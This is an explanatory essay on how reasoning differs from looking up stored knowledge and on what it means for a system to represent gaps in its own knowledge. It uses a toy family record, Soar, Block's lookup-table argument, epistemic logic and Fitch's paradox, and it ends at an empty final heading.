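# Reasoning, stored knowledge and knowing what one lacks

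## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Reasoning, unlike recall, uses information one already has to reach a conclusion one did not yet have. Most people who name the capital of France remember it, while most people who multiply 37 by 48 have to work it out. Similarly, a computerized phone directory looks up numbers, while a route planner computes a path that nobody entered beforehand. People can also notice that they lack an answer, and philosophers, logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how.

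According to one argument, reasoning and representing what one lacks each require the other. If this is right, a machine that doesn't represent its own gaps is not reasoning, however good its answers are, and one that does represent them must be reasoning. But "knowledge", "lack" and "represent" all have loose everyday uses, and how convincing the argument seems depends on which use one picks. A very small example helps to make their meanings precise.

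### Four questions for a family record

Suppose a computer file describes a family. It has four names, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, and two relations, parent and grandparent. It stores two facts, that Ann is Bob's parent and that Bob is Cal's parent, and one rule, that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To answer a question, a short separate program looks up facts and applies the rule. Many real systems also keep their statements separate from the program that draws conclusions from them. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a survey of the branch of AI that builds such systems, gives a practical reason: people can add, remove or correct a statement without changing the program.

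When asked whether Ann is Bob's parent, the program finds the entry and returns it. The entry is stored knowledge, which is information that a system can return by looking it up, with little or no transformation.

Is Ann Cal's grandparent? No entry gives the answer, so the record has a storage gap. The program can still get there. It finds that Ann is Bob's parent, finds that Bob is Cal's parent, and applies the rule. The answer is a derived result, and the computation that produced it counts as reasoning in a minimal sense, since it took the system from what it had to something it did not have in usable form. (The line between storing and deriving is less tidy than this suggests, since the program could save the new entry and look it up next time.)

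The question of whether Ann is Dee's parent exposes a derivation gap, meaning that the record neither stores the answer nor contains anything from which it follows. It would be a mistake for the program to answer "no", because nothing in the record rules Ann out. *FLUX*, a paper on a method for programming robots and other agents, gives a test for what an agent knows. An agent knows that something is so exactly when it is true in every state of the world that fits the agent's information. To check, one assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The assumption that Ann is not Cal's grandparent contradicts the two facts and the rule, so the record settles that question. No contradiction follows from assuming either that Ann is Dee's parent or that she is not, so the record leaves that question open. The paper's example is a robot that knows one room is unoccupied but does not know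 whether a certain office is free.

Many programs skip the test and treat a missing entry as a "no". The manual for Soar, a software framework for building artificial agents, gives an example in which a rule counts a toy block as clear if the current description puts no other block on top of it. That works well when the description covers every block on the table. The same policy would turn a blank in the family record into a statement about Dee's parentage that would be false, or true only by luck. The record gives no way to tell whether the policy is safe, because it includes no statement of what it covers. Knowledge bases commonly lack such a statement, and according to *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), a critique of attempts to put machine-readable knowledge on the web, there is no standard way to write one. Existing descriptions of datasets record where the data is and what a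 service supports technically, but not which questions its holder can competently answer.

A program can also fail on a question whose answer does follow, because inference is often computationally hard. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* warns that building a procedure that draws all and only the right conclusions can be difficult or impossible in practice. A program that runs out of time on a long chain of grandparents has not hit a derivation gap, but a user who gets no answer may be unable to tell the difference.

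The program cannot turn a question about Cal's blood type into a search, because its file has names and two family relations but no term for blood. This is unawareness, which means not having a question in mind at all, as opposed to having it and lacking the answer. A physician who lived before anyone discovered blood groups was unaware in this sense, whereas a nurse looking at an empty box marked "blood type" only lacks the answer. Silva notes in *Awareness*, a survey of the topic in epistemology, that people can be aware or ignorant of properties as well as facts. This fits the blood-type case, since the record lacks the property itself and with it every fact about who has which type. The program might print "unknown term" in reply, but it would print the same thing for a misspelling of "parent", so the message is weak evidence that anything in the system represents a missing fact about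 Cal.

### The argument and its two halves

The argument has two parts. First, a system that only looks things up needs no view of what is missing, because a lookup either returns something or it doesn't. Reasoning starts when the stored knowledge doesn't contain the answer. To go further, a system has to register that it does not yet have the answer and keep track of what it is looking for, or its steps would have no direction. Second, a missing fact is not an item in the store, so no lookup can return it. To represent it, a system has to work with the question itself, compare the question with what it has, and conclude that it remains open, which on this argument is already reasoning.

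The first half yields the necessity claim, that a system can reason only if it represents what it lacks. The second yields the exclusivity claim, that only a system that reasons can represent what it lacks. The two are easy to confuse because each is the converse of the other. Let R be the set of systems that reason and G the set of systems that represent what they lack. The necessity claim is that R is a subset of G, and the exclusivity claim is that G is a subset of R. The two sets are the same only if both claims hold.

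Either claim could be true without the other. If every reasoner represents its gaps, but so does a plain filing system in which a clerk has stamped "parent not known" on Dee's card, then the necessity claim holds and the exclusivity claim fails. If only reasoners represent gaps, but some reasoners manage without doing so, then the exclusivity claim holds and the necessity claim fails. For example, the family program might apply its grandparent rule to every new entry as it arrives, without having a pending question or representing any gap. People disagree about whether the stamped card really represents anything and whether applying the rule automatically is really reasoning.

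When the program searches for Dee's parents and finds nothing, the search ends in an empty result. This result is a gap signal, an internal state that varies with whether knowledge is missing, even if the system does not represent anything as missing. A represented gap is a state whose content is that some question is unanswered, and which the system can use in further steps, for instance to ask Dee for a birth certificate. Both claims concern represented gaps. If a gap signal were enough, a bare lookup that comes back empty would refute the exclusivity claim.

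No single publication appears to set out the whole argument, but material for it exists in several fields. Logicians have examined negative introspection, the principle that if someone does not know something, they know that they do not know it. Psychologists study the sense of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The closest precedent for the necessity half of the argument comes from Soar, whose design *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes in detail.

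A Soar agent proceeds by choosing and applying operators, which are roughly the steps it could take. Stored rules propose operators, rank them and carry them out. Sometimes the rules propose no operator, fail to rank several, or select one but provide no way to apply it. Each of these failures is called an impasse. Soar then opens a separate workspace, called a substate, where the agent can plan, search its memories or consult the outside world until the impasse is resolved. For example, a robot may need to reach another room but have no rule for choosing among the adjacent ones. In the substate, it uses internal models of its moves to work out where each would lead and compares the results. Soar can then save the outcome as a new rule, so that next time no impasse arises and the robot moves without deliberating.

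So in Soar, deliberate reasoning begins when the system detects a lack of knowledge, which is very nearly the necessity claim built into software. But this is a design decision about one architecture, so it cannot show that every reasoner must work this way. Soar also has a class of inference rules that opponents of the claim can cite. According to its manual, these rules, which include the one about clear blocks, draw conclusions about the current situation whenever their conditions match, with no impasse and no substate. A defender of the necessity claim can reply that this is mere rule-following and that only the deliberate kind deserves to be called reasoning. But if nothing counts as reasoning unless it starts from a detected lack, the claim becomes true by definition and uninformative.

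### Two senses of "knowledge"

So far "knowledge" has meant information available for use. Computer scientists normally use the word this way, but most philosophers mean something much stronger. On their traditional account, to know something is to have a justified true belief. Even that may be too weak. Someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep, in a field where a real sheep is out of sight, has a justified true belief that the field contains a sheep, but doesn't seem to know it.

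In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) tried to connect how philosophers and machine-learning researchers talk about knowledge. They noted that machine-learning researchers often credit a system with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in a blank such as "The capital of Germany is __". They then worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a machine. One requires a true belief that coheres with everything else the system believes. Another requires a justification, a third an honest aim at the truth, and a fourth success in making relevant predictions. The fifth treats knowledge as basic and not open to analysis.

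The choice of standard affects whether a model counts as knowing something. When the researchers questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small AI model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. By the coherence standard, it does not know that platypuses are mammals. By the justification standard it does, because it correctly explained why they are when asked to reason step by step. It also counts as knowing this by the predictive standard, since the belief that mammals do not lay eggs is right most of the time.

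In 2024, the same researchers surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. They asked whether AI models of this kind knew things at the time. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. The models have changed a lot since then, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what "know" means.

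The weaker sense is enough for the two claims. Stored knowledge need not be justified or even true, since someone may have typed the wrong parent into the family record. Philosophy still offers a useful distinction between having knowledge and having a view about one's knowledge. Melis (2023), in *Normative Defeaters and the Alleged Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge*, contrasts animal knowledge with reflective knowledge. Reflective knowledge requires the ability to take a view on the standing of one's own beliefs, and animal knowledge does not. A dog can know where its bowl is without any opinion on how well it knows this. What the family record holds is, at best, close to animal knowledge. A represented gap looks more like reflective knowledge, but the fit is imperfect because Melis's distinction concerns the standing of attitudes that someone has, while a gap concerns an answer that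 someone lacks.

### Language models, and what would count as evidence

Llama-3 is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which come to store many facts from the text, though not as separate entries that anyone could read off. A language model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such steps before it answers.

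The distinction between storing and deriving is harder to apply to a language model than to the family record, because a model is harder to inspect. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* gives the example of the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model either has the date in its weights or lacks it, and answering seems to require no deduction. Yet writing out a chain of thought can help a model recall such facts. A model that fails to give an answer on the first attempt may therefore still have it stored.

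Testing the necessity claim requires evidence from inside systems as well as from their answers. The claim would gain support if many kinds of reasoner turned out to have a state that marks the open question, and if removing that state stopped their reasoning. A single clear case of reasoning without such a state would refute the claim, but the dispute over Soar's automatic rules suggests that it will be hard to agree on what counts as a clear case.

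To test the exclusivity claim, one looks instead for a system that derives nothing and still represents a gap. It can be hard to tell whether a system qualifies. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) suggest that each part of a human-like cognitive architecture, including memory, should post a short report on its own state for the rest of the system to use. Memory might report that a retrieval failed, or that an answer seems to be there but has not come out. In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe", and memory reports that the word is uncommon. The agent decides to search its memory of past games, which returns no particular game but reports that the word is very familiar. The agent infers from the two reports that "tripe" was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, and rejects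 it. The inference and the decision to search again are both reasoning, but the reports themselves come from memory. Someone who doubts the exclusivity claim will ask why a report of failed retrieval does not already represent a gap, and a defender will answer that the report is only a signal until something uses it.

The same difficulty affects tests on language models. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on a research forum, finds that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions on that basis, and that this ability differs between factual questions and questions that call for reasoning. This is good evidence of a gap signal that affects behaviour, but it leaves open whether the model represents any particular question as unanswered. What a model writes can be more specific. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention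 on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts sentences from chains of thought by whether they state that some needed information is missing, and excludes those that only express being stuck or hedge in a general way. This is close to the difference between a signal and a represented gap, applied to text, although a model might write the right sentence and then make no use of it.

Experiments that train models to reason and then measure how often the models detect missing information also bear on the two claims, but only indirectly. They can show whether reasoning helps or hurts, but both claims are about what is possible, and a model that detects more gaps after such training may have detected some of them before.

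## Stored knowledge and results worked out from it

Both claims depend on a real difference between looking an answer up and working it out. Multiplication is a good example because the table entries and steps each method needs are easy to count. A table listing the product of every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would take roughly three thousand years to fill it. The method taught in school needs a table of only 100 entries, the products of single digits. One multiplies each digit of the first number by each digit of the second, which takes 100 of these small products, and then adds the results in the right columns.

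Memory can replace computation to almost any extent. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses the example of a person who knows the single-digit products by heart. If she also knew every product of two-digit and three-digit numbers, she would not have to solve such problems at all. She could then use her larger table on ten-digit numbers too, by cutting each number into blocks and treating each block as she used to treat a digit. Bigger blocks mean more to memorize and less to do:

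| Size of block | Entries in the table | Lookups for one ten-digit product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100 | 100 |
| 2 digits | 10,000 | 25 |
| 5 digits | 10 billion | 4 |
| 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 1 |

All four methods use a stored table and give the same product. With ten-digit blocks, the product itself is stored knowledge. With smaller blocks, it is a derived result, because the person has to combine several entries to get a number that none of them contains.

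The full table also grows much faster with the length of the numbers than the work in the school method does. For numbers of n digits, the table needs about 10²ⁿ entries, while the school method needs n² small products. Going from ten digits to eleven makes the table a hundred times as large but raises the number of small products only from 100 to 121.

### Answers saved from earlier

Programmers often write functions that save their past answers. Suppose such a function multiplies 37 by 48 using the school method and saves the result, 1,776. If someone enters the same two numbers again and the function returns the saved answer, is it reasoning?

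The first time, the system reasons, at least in the minimal sense. The second time it only looks up the answer, even though the function, the question and the answer are the same. So reasoning is something a system does on a particular occasion. Calling something "a system that reasons" can only mean that it can derive some results, since every such system also looks things up. Soar also moves from reasoning to lookup when it saves the outcome of its deliberation as a new rule.

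The function also has to check whether it already has an answer. If it finds none, it switches to the long method. The empty result is a gap signal that controls when the reasoning happens, although the code needs only an ordinary "if not found" instruction to do this.

Speed is a poor guide to whether an answer was recalled or worked out, because recall can be slow and derivation can be fast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives two examples in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). You have probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime, but it may take you a while to remember it. You can see immediately that 83,190 is not prime, because it ends in zero, even though you have probably never come across that fact before.

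### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to attack the popular view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Block imagined a team of programmers who record on tape every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. When a person types a sentence, a very simple machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

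If the programmers have done their job, the machine can keep this up for an hour, whatever the person types. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block discussed a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a view.

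Block's machine derives nothing during the conversation, because every reply was already on its tape. Like the function that saves its answers, it looks up stored results, but the programmers did the enormous amount of reasoning needed to produce them.

McDermott (2013) raised two objections in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The first is that nobody would have to write the table. If a computer model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could convert that model into a table covering one hour of conversation. The table might then be an optimized version of an intelligent program, and just as intelligent as the original.

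McDermott also objects that calling something a table leaves open how it gets from one entry to the next. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a limited number of states, so one could draw its possible behavior as a branching diagram like Block's. McDermott estimated that the diagram for an hour's conversation would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branching points. But a machine needs only about 50,000 bits to record which point it has reached, and those bits could encode the conversation's topic or the other speaker's name, which the machine might use to compute its reply.

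The first objection counts against Block's verdict on intelligence, but makes little difference to whether the machine reasons. If an automatic procedure fills the table, that procedure has worked out the answers in advance, and the finished table still only returns them. The second objection matters more here, because it means that a list of questions and answers or a diagram of states is not enough to show whether a system looks its answers up or works them out, and one has to know how it produces them. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami's reply to Block, puts more weight on behavior. Ben-Yami argues that the way the machine uses language, rather than the way it processes information, reveals its lack of intelligence.

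A program's size can provide some evidence about how it works, even without looking inside it. Aaronson describes an argument of this kind made by critics of the philosopher John Searle. They agreed that a giant lookup table would not understand what it types, but pointed out that no such table could fit in the universe. They argued that to explain how a compact program could hold a normal conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but draws no conclusion from it about which programs would be conscious.

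The argument seems strong for reasoning in the minimal sense. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so it has no room to store 10²⁰ separate products. Someone who can multiply any two ten-digit numbers must therefore be working out at least some of the answers. But we can't infer which ones, since they may remember the product we asked about.

### How deduction can teach anything

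Working something out can give you an answer you did not have, even though, in deduction at least, the answer already follows from what you believe. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives an everyday example in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. She might know that today is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain campus parking lot on Wednesdays, and still not realize that she should avoid it today.

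According to a standard theory of information, the conclusion would tell her nothing new. The theory measures what a statement conveys by the possibilities it rules out. Two yes-or-no questions, whether it is Wednesday and whether she should avoid the lot, give four possible combinations. "Today is Wednesday" rules out two of them. "If it is Wednesday, I should avoid the lot" rules out one more, in which it is Wednesday and the lot is fine. The conclusion, "I should avoid the lot today", also rules out two combinations, but the premises already ruled out both.

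D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, set out the usual formulas. If Pr(P) is the probability that a statement P is true, then the content of P is 1 − Pr(P), and its informativeness in bits is −log₂ Pr(P). Suppose the four combinations are equally likely. The two premises together have a probability of 1/4, so they carry 2 bits. Adding the conclusion leaves the probability at 1/4 and the total at 2 bits. The same is true of every valid deduction, because a conclusion that follows from some premises cannot rule out anything that they leave open.

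This is hard to accept as a complete account, because it implies that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory learns nothing from its theorems. In 1973 the philosopher and logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction". He thought deduction obviously gives us new information in some sense, since logic and mathematics would otherwise have no point.

Other philosophers had tried to explain the problem away. Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be new to us only in the psychological sense that we had not noticed the axioms contained it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could recognize what follows just by looking. Truth tables come close to this for propositional logic, the logic of whole sentences joined by words like "and", "or" and "if". A truth table lists every way the basic sentences can be true or false, so we can check whether the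 conclusion is true wherever the premises are. But a table for n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, over a billion for 30 sentences. And in first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

Hintikka's own answer was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction never increases depth information, the standard kind, and in first-order logic there is no general method for computing how much of it a statement has. Surface information is computable, and deduction increases it when a step in the argument brings new individuals into consideration.

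One example of such steps comes from Lombrozo, with the names changed to those in the family record. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Ann loves Bob. It follows that Cal loves Dee, though few people see this immediately. Ann loves someone, so everyone loves Ann, including Dee. Dee therefore loves someone too, so everyone loves Dee, including Cal. Working this out requires considering how Dee feels about Ann, which neither premise explicitly mentions.

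On Hintikka's account, surface and depth information are the same in propositional logic, so all propositional reasoning is uninformative. He thought this was right, because a mechanical test like the truth table can always determine whether a conclusion follows. D'Agostino and Floridi object that such a test is probably not feasible for large problems. If no one can carry out the test, it is odd to claim that the conclusion was available all along.

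They propose to grade propositional reasoning by how much it relies on virtual information, meaning information that one has to suppose temporarily although the premises do not contain it. Getting from "A or B" and "not A" to B requires no suppositions. But to get from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" to C, one has to try out a possibility that the premises leave open, for instance by assuming A and then assuming B. A reasoner who never makes suppositions can still check an inference in a time that grows only with the square of the problem's length. Allowing suppositions within suppositions takes more time but makes more conclusions reachable, and as the permitted depth increases, the reasoner approaches full propositional logic. More generally, D'Agostino argues in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) that real reasoners can approximate the ideal reasoner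 of the standard theory as their computing resources grow.

I find this the most natural solution to the puzzle, since it explains why the parking conclusion seems trivial and why a long proof does not.

### Knowledge without omniscience

Logics of knowledge have a version of the same problem. Many of them define knowledge as FLUX does, by what holds in every state that fits the agent's information, so the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. But Aaronson points out that real people can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rules of chess without knowing whether White can always force a win.

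A logically omniscient agent already knows the answer to any question whose answer it could derive, so it can have only derivation gaps. A logic that assumes such agents therefore cannot describe someone who is halfway through a calculation. One could avoid the problem by treating a person's knowledge as a list of sentences that need not include what follows from them. Aaronson objects that this does not explain how or why people know what they know.

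Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Implicit belief is logically omniscient, but explicit belief has a weaker logic, in which Lombrozo can believe both of her premises about parking without believing the conclusion. In the family record, the two facts and the rule are explicit, and the conclusion that Ann is Cal's grandparent is implicit.

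Levesque's implicit beliefs still include consequences that would take a billion years to derive. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* offers a more realistic model for robots. Each agent has an initial set of beliefs and a process for drawing conclusions from them, but the process need not reach every conclusion, so the model can account for the agent's limited resources. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* adds a different restriction. Roughly, agents must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. The family record is limited in this way because it has no term for blood type, and more computing time would not remove that limit.

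Even with limited resources, it can be unclear what someone knows. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could check in their heads that 43 × 37 is 1,591, for instance by noticing that (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. Yet the two answers seem to have the same content, so it is hard to say whether people who can only check the product know the factors.

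Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method for answering questions of a certain form in a reasonable time. A person may have a fast method for checking a product but only a slow one for finding factors. This view makes sense of Stalnaker's example, but it means we can't describe what people know without mentioning the questions they face.

### Learning by thinking

Lombrozo argues that people can learn by rearranging what is already in their minds because the form in which a mind represents something affects what it can do with it. It is easier to see whether a number is even in ordinary digits than in Roman numerals, and different methods of addition work on each. Similarly, once Lombrozo has concluded that she should avoid the lot today, she can turn the other way, allow extra time to walk back to her car, and tell a colleague where to park. She could not do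 any of this while her two beliefs about Wednesdays remained separate.

She applies the same idea to learning through explanation, simulation and analogy. If three interlocking gears sit in a row and the left one turns clockwise, most people work out which way the right one turns by picturing the movement. They may never have put what they know about gears into words, but the picture gives them a conclusion they can state and use.

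Thinking can also expose a lack of knowledge. People tend to overestimate how well they understand zippers and microwave ovens, and they lower their estimates after trying to explain how these things work. This fits the exclusivity claim, since they notice the gap when they try to explain. The support is weak, though, because the finding does not show that this is the only way to discover a gap.

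According to Lombrozo, minds don't work out all the consequences of a new fact as soon as they learn it because the consequences are endless, memory and time are limited, and nobody knows in advance which ones will be useful. An early mistake would also spread. It is often better to wait for a question and then work out the answer. She expects this to vary with a system's resources, so a system with very reliable storage might recall an answer, while one with less reliable recall might work it out again.

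### Preparation and deliberation

Allen Newell, one of the designers of Soar, described this choice as a trade-off between preparation, the knowledge a system stores before it faces a problem, and deliberation, the searching it does once it faces one. Different mixtures of the two can produce equally good performance.

Newell drew his comparison from chess. A human master recognizes tens of thousands of patterns and considers perhaps a hundred positions before making a move. The strong chess programs of the 1980s had far less stored knowledge but looked at millions of positions. The master still searched, and the programs still used stored rules to judge the positions they reached, so the comparison doesn't show that only one of them reasoned.

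In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) describe an ideal agent that is outside the trade-off. It can apply everything it knows to every choice, with no limits on memory or processing. If it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. They define a system's intelligence by how closely it approximates this ideal, which no physical system can reach across a wide range of goals. The agent has much in common with the logically omniscient one, but they use it as a standard to approach, not to describe real agents. Soar gets closer to this standard by turning deliberation into preparation, since each rule it saves lets it skip a later search.

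A 2025 definition makes the trade-off measurable, using two terms from psychology. A system's crystallized intelligence is how well it performs with minimal thought, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is how much it improves when it uses its full capacity for thought. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a network that suggests moves and a procedure that searches ahead. AlphaGo's crystallized intelligence would be how well the network plays without the search, and its fluid intelligence would be how much the search improves its play.

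Suppose a student gets 60 questions out of 100 right when answering immediately, and 85 right with an hour to think. Her crystallized score is 60 and her fluid score is the improvement, 25. The fluid score is hard to interpret without the crystallized score, because a student who gets 95 right immediately can improve by at most 5, however good he is at thinking. The fluid score measures how much extra steps help, but it doesn't isolate reasoning, because part of the improvement may come from recall. People sometimes remember a fact only after searching their memory for a while, and language models can recall some facts better when they write out a chain of thought.

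### A difference of degree

Critics of the distinction can point out that retrieval is itself computation. A program has to convert a question into a location in memory, or go through a list until it finds a match. Block's machine has to search an extremely long tape before it can type anything. In multiplication, the school method gradually becomes the full table as the blocks of digits get larger. Perhaps computations differ only in how much work they take, and we call a result "stored" when getting it takes little work.

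One can accept most of this and still keep the distinction by making it relative to a question and a budget of steps. Let t be the number of steps a particular system needs to answer a particular question, with t infinite if it never reaches the answer. Let s be a small number of steps that allows for a lookup, and let b be a larger number, the most steps the system can take. If t is at most s, the answer counts as stored. If t is more than s but at most b, the system can derive it. If t is more than b, the system lacks the answer for present purposes. Different choices of s and b draw the lines in different places, but once they are chosen, each case falls into exactly one category.

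Counting steps would classify the quick inference about 83,190 as a lookup and the slow memory of 91 as a derivation, so it helps to ask what the answer depends on as well. Deleting the entry for 37 × 48 from a full multiplication table removes that answer and no others. The school method has no such entry, and deleting 7 × 8 from its small table would affect 37 × 48 along with a vast number of other products. This suggests that an answer is stored when it depends on an entry of its own, and derived when it depends on pieces that also serve many other questions. The test is much harder to apply to a brain or a language model, where there is no separate entry to delete.

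A difference of degree can also be very large. Aaronson argues that philosophers should pay attention to whether the resources a task needs grow exponentially with its length, like the size of the full multiplication table, or only as a fixed power of its length, like the work in the school method. This difference does not depend on the details of a particular computer, as the difference between n steps and 2n steps may, and it soon determines what anyone can do in practice.

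Still, it would be risky to define intelligence by the ability to avoid exponential growth. Block considers this proposal and notes that human thinking may not avoid such growth either, and may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. Growth rates are good evidence about how a system gets its answers, but a method that needs a lot of computing resources can still be a way of reasoning.

Whether someone lacks an answer also depends on how many steps they can take to work it out. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. There is certainly a next prime, and a simple program would eventually find it. But Aaronson notes that nobody would have called that next prime "known", because nobody had an efficient method for finding it. The answer follows from the rules of arithmetic, so strictly this is not a derivation gap, but it was effectively one for anyone limited to a practical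 number of steps.

With one lookup in the family record, the program cannot work out whether Ann is Cal's grandparent, but with slightly more lookups it can. It cannot work out whether Ann is Dee's parent however many lookups it is allowed. A system that has to choose between thinking for longer and asking for help needs some way to tell these situations apart, and it may be unable to do so while its search is still running. A system could represent "I haven't worked it out yet" without being able to represent "I don't have enough information."

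## What it is to lack knowledge and to represent the lack

A system can also lack an answer without representing the lack at all. "Not knowing" can refer to at least five easily confused conditions: not knowing something, being uncertain about it, having a gap signal, representing the gap, and knowing that one does not know. Each can occur without the next, and the family record can illustrate all five.

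The record doesn't contain Cal's blood type, but it isn't uncertain about it either. Being uncertain means having a question that one's information leaves open, and the record has no terms for expressing that question.

In that sense the record is uncertain whether Ann is Dee's parent, even when no program is reading the file. There is no gap signal at such times, because no search has returned an empty result.

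A program might search for Dee's parents, find nothing, print "no" and stop. It would then have had a gap signal without representing the question as open.

A better program might represent its gaps by adding "Is Ann Dee's parent?" to a list of open questions, which it later uses to ask relatives for documents. If someone then adds Dee's birth certificate to the file but nobody updates the list, the program still represents a gap. It doesn't know that it lacks the answer, though, because that is now false, and nobody can know something false. For the program to know that it does not know, the question must actually be open, and the program must have a good basis for listing it, such as a completed check that the file implies neither yes nor no.

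### A logic of knowledge

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, makes these distinctions more exact. Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p", where p stands for any statement, and ¬ for "not". So ¬Kp means that the agent does not know that p, while K¬p means that it knows p to be false. An agent does not know whether p if both ¬Kp and ¬K¬p are true of it, as they are of the family record when p is "Ann is Dee's parent".

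On the usual interpretation of K, which goes back to work by Hintikka in 1962, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits its information, where a possible world is a complete way that things might be. The test in *FLUX* uses the same idea.

People can also know things about their own knowledge, so K can apply to a statement that already contains a K. Three principles come up constantly:

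- **Truth:** if the agent knows that p, then p is true (Kp → p).
- **Positive introspection:** if the agent knows that p, it knows that it knows (Kp → KKp).
- **Negative introspection:** if the agent does not know that p, it knows that it does not know (¬Kp → K¬Kp).

All three hold in a simple model that economists often use. The model sorts the possible worlds into groups, and the agent can always tell which group it is in but never which world within the group. The agent therefore knows whatever is true in every world of its group. Suppose the agent does not know that p. Then p is false in at least one world of its group, so the agent does not know that p in any world of the group. It therefore knows that it does not know that p.

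Schipper (2014), in a handbook chapter also titled *Awareness*, explains that economists assume negative introspection to describe agents who make no mistakes in processing information. Such agents could not lack knowledge without knowing that they lacked it.

### Wrongly thinking that one knows

Real people are not like that, because they sometimes think they know things that are false. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives the example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable. In fact it is losing money and hiding this through fraud. Let p be "the firm is profitable":

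1. Since p is false, the investor does not know that p.
2. He believes that he does know it.
3. Nobody knows the opposite of what they believe, so he does not know that he does not know it.

The first and third lines together contradict negative introspection. The argument needs only two assumptions, that knowledge requires truth and that people don't know the opposite of what they believe. One might doubt the second assumption for someone with conflicting beliefs, but nothing suggests that the investor's beliefs conflict.

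The same problem arises in the family record if someone has typed in the wrong parent for Bob. A search returns the wrong entry, so there is no empty result to signal a gap. A method that detects gaps by looking for blanks will miss every gap that an error has filled. The psychologist Michael Smithson calls such an error a "false conviction" and, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, distinguishes it from matters that we have never thought of.

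Even a reasoner that makes no mistakes may be unable to prove that it cannot reach some answer, so false belief is not the only obstacle to knowing what one lacks.

### Why a known gap takes the form of a question

Suppose a person has no false beliefs and examines her own knowledge carefully. There is still something about her ignorance that she cannot know. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that turns on a very short proof. It shows that nobody can know a statement of the form "p is true and I do not know it". With ∧ for "and", the proof runs:

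1. Suppose the agent knows that p is true and that it does not know p: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so the agent knows p: Kp.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true, including the second half of the statement, so the agent does not know p: ¬Kp.

The last two lines contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

Other people can know such a statement about the agent. If Ann is Dee's parent, Dee can know both that Ann is her parent and that the family record doesn't contain this fact. But she can't enter both facts in the record without making the second false, because the record would then contain the first.

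The proof leads to Fitch's paradox, which challenges the view of some philosophers that every truth is knowable in principle. If there is a truth p that nobody ever knows, then "p is true and nobody ever knows it" is also a truth, and by the same reasoning nobody could know that truth. So if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by someone at some time, which is very hard to believe.

The proof limits what a reasoner can know about the gaps in its own knowledge. It can't know both that p is true and that it doesn't know p, but it can know that it doesn't know whether p is true. The program can know that it lacks the answer about Ann and Dee, and even that the true answer is either "yes" or "no", but it can't know which of the two it is missing.

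This gives some support to the thinking behind the exclusivity claim. A represented gap has to present p without asserting it, much as a question does, so it can't be the missing fact with a label attached. But the card a clerk has stamped "parent not known" also leaves the answer open, so Fitch's proof doesn't show that only a reasoner can represent a gap.

### Having no question in mind

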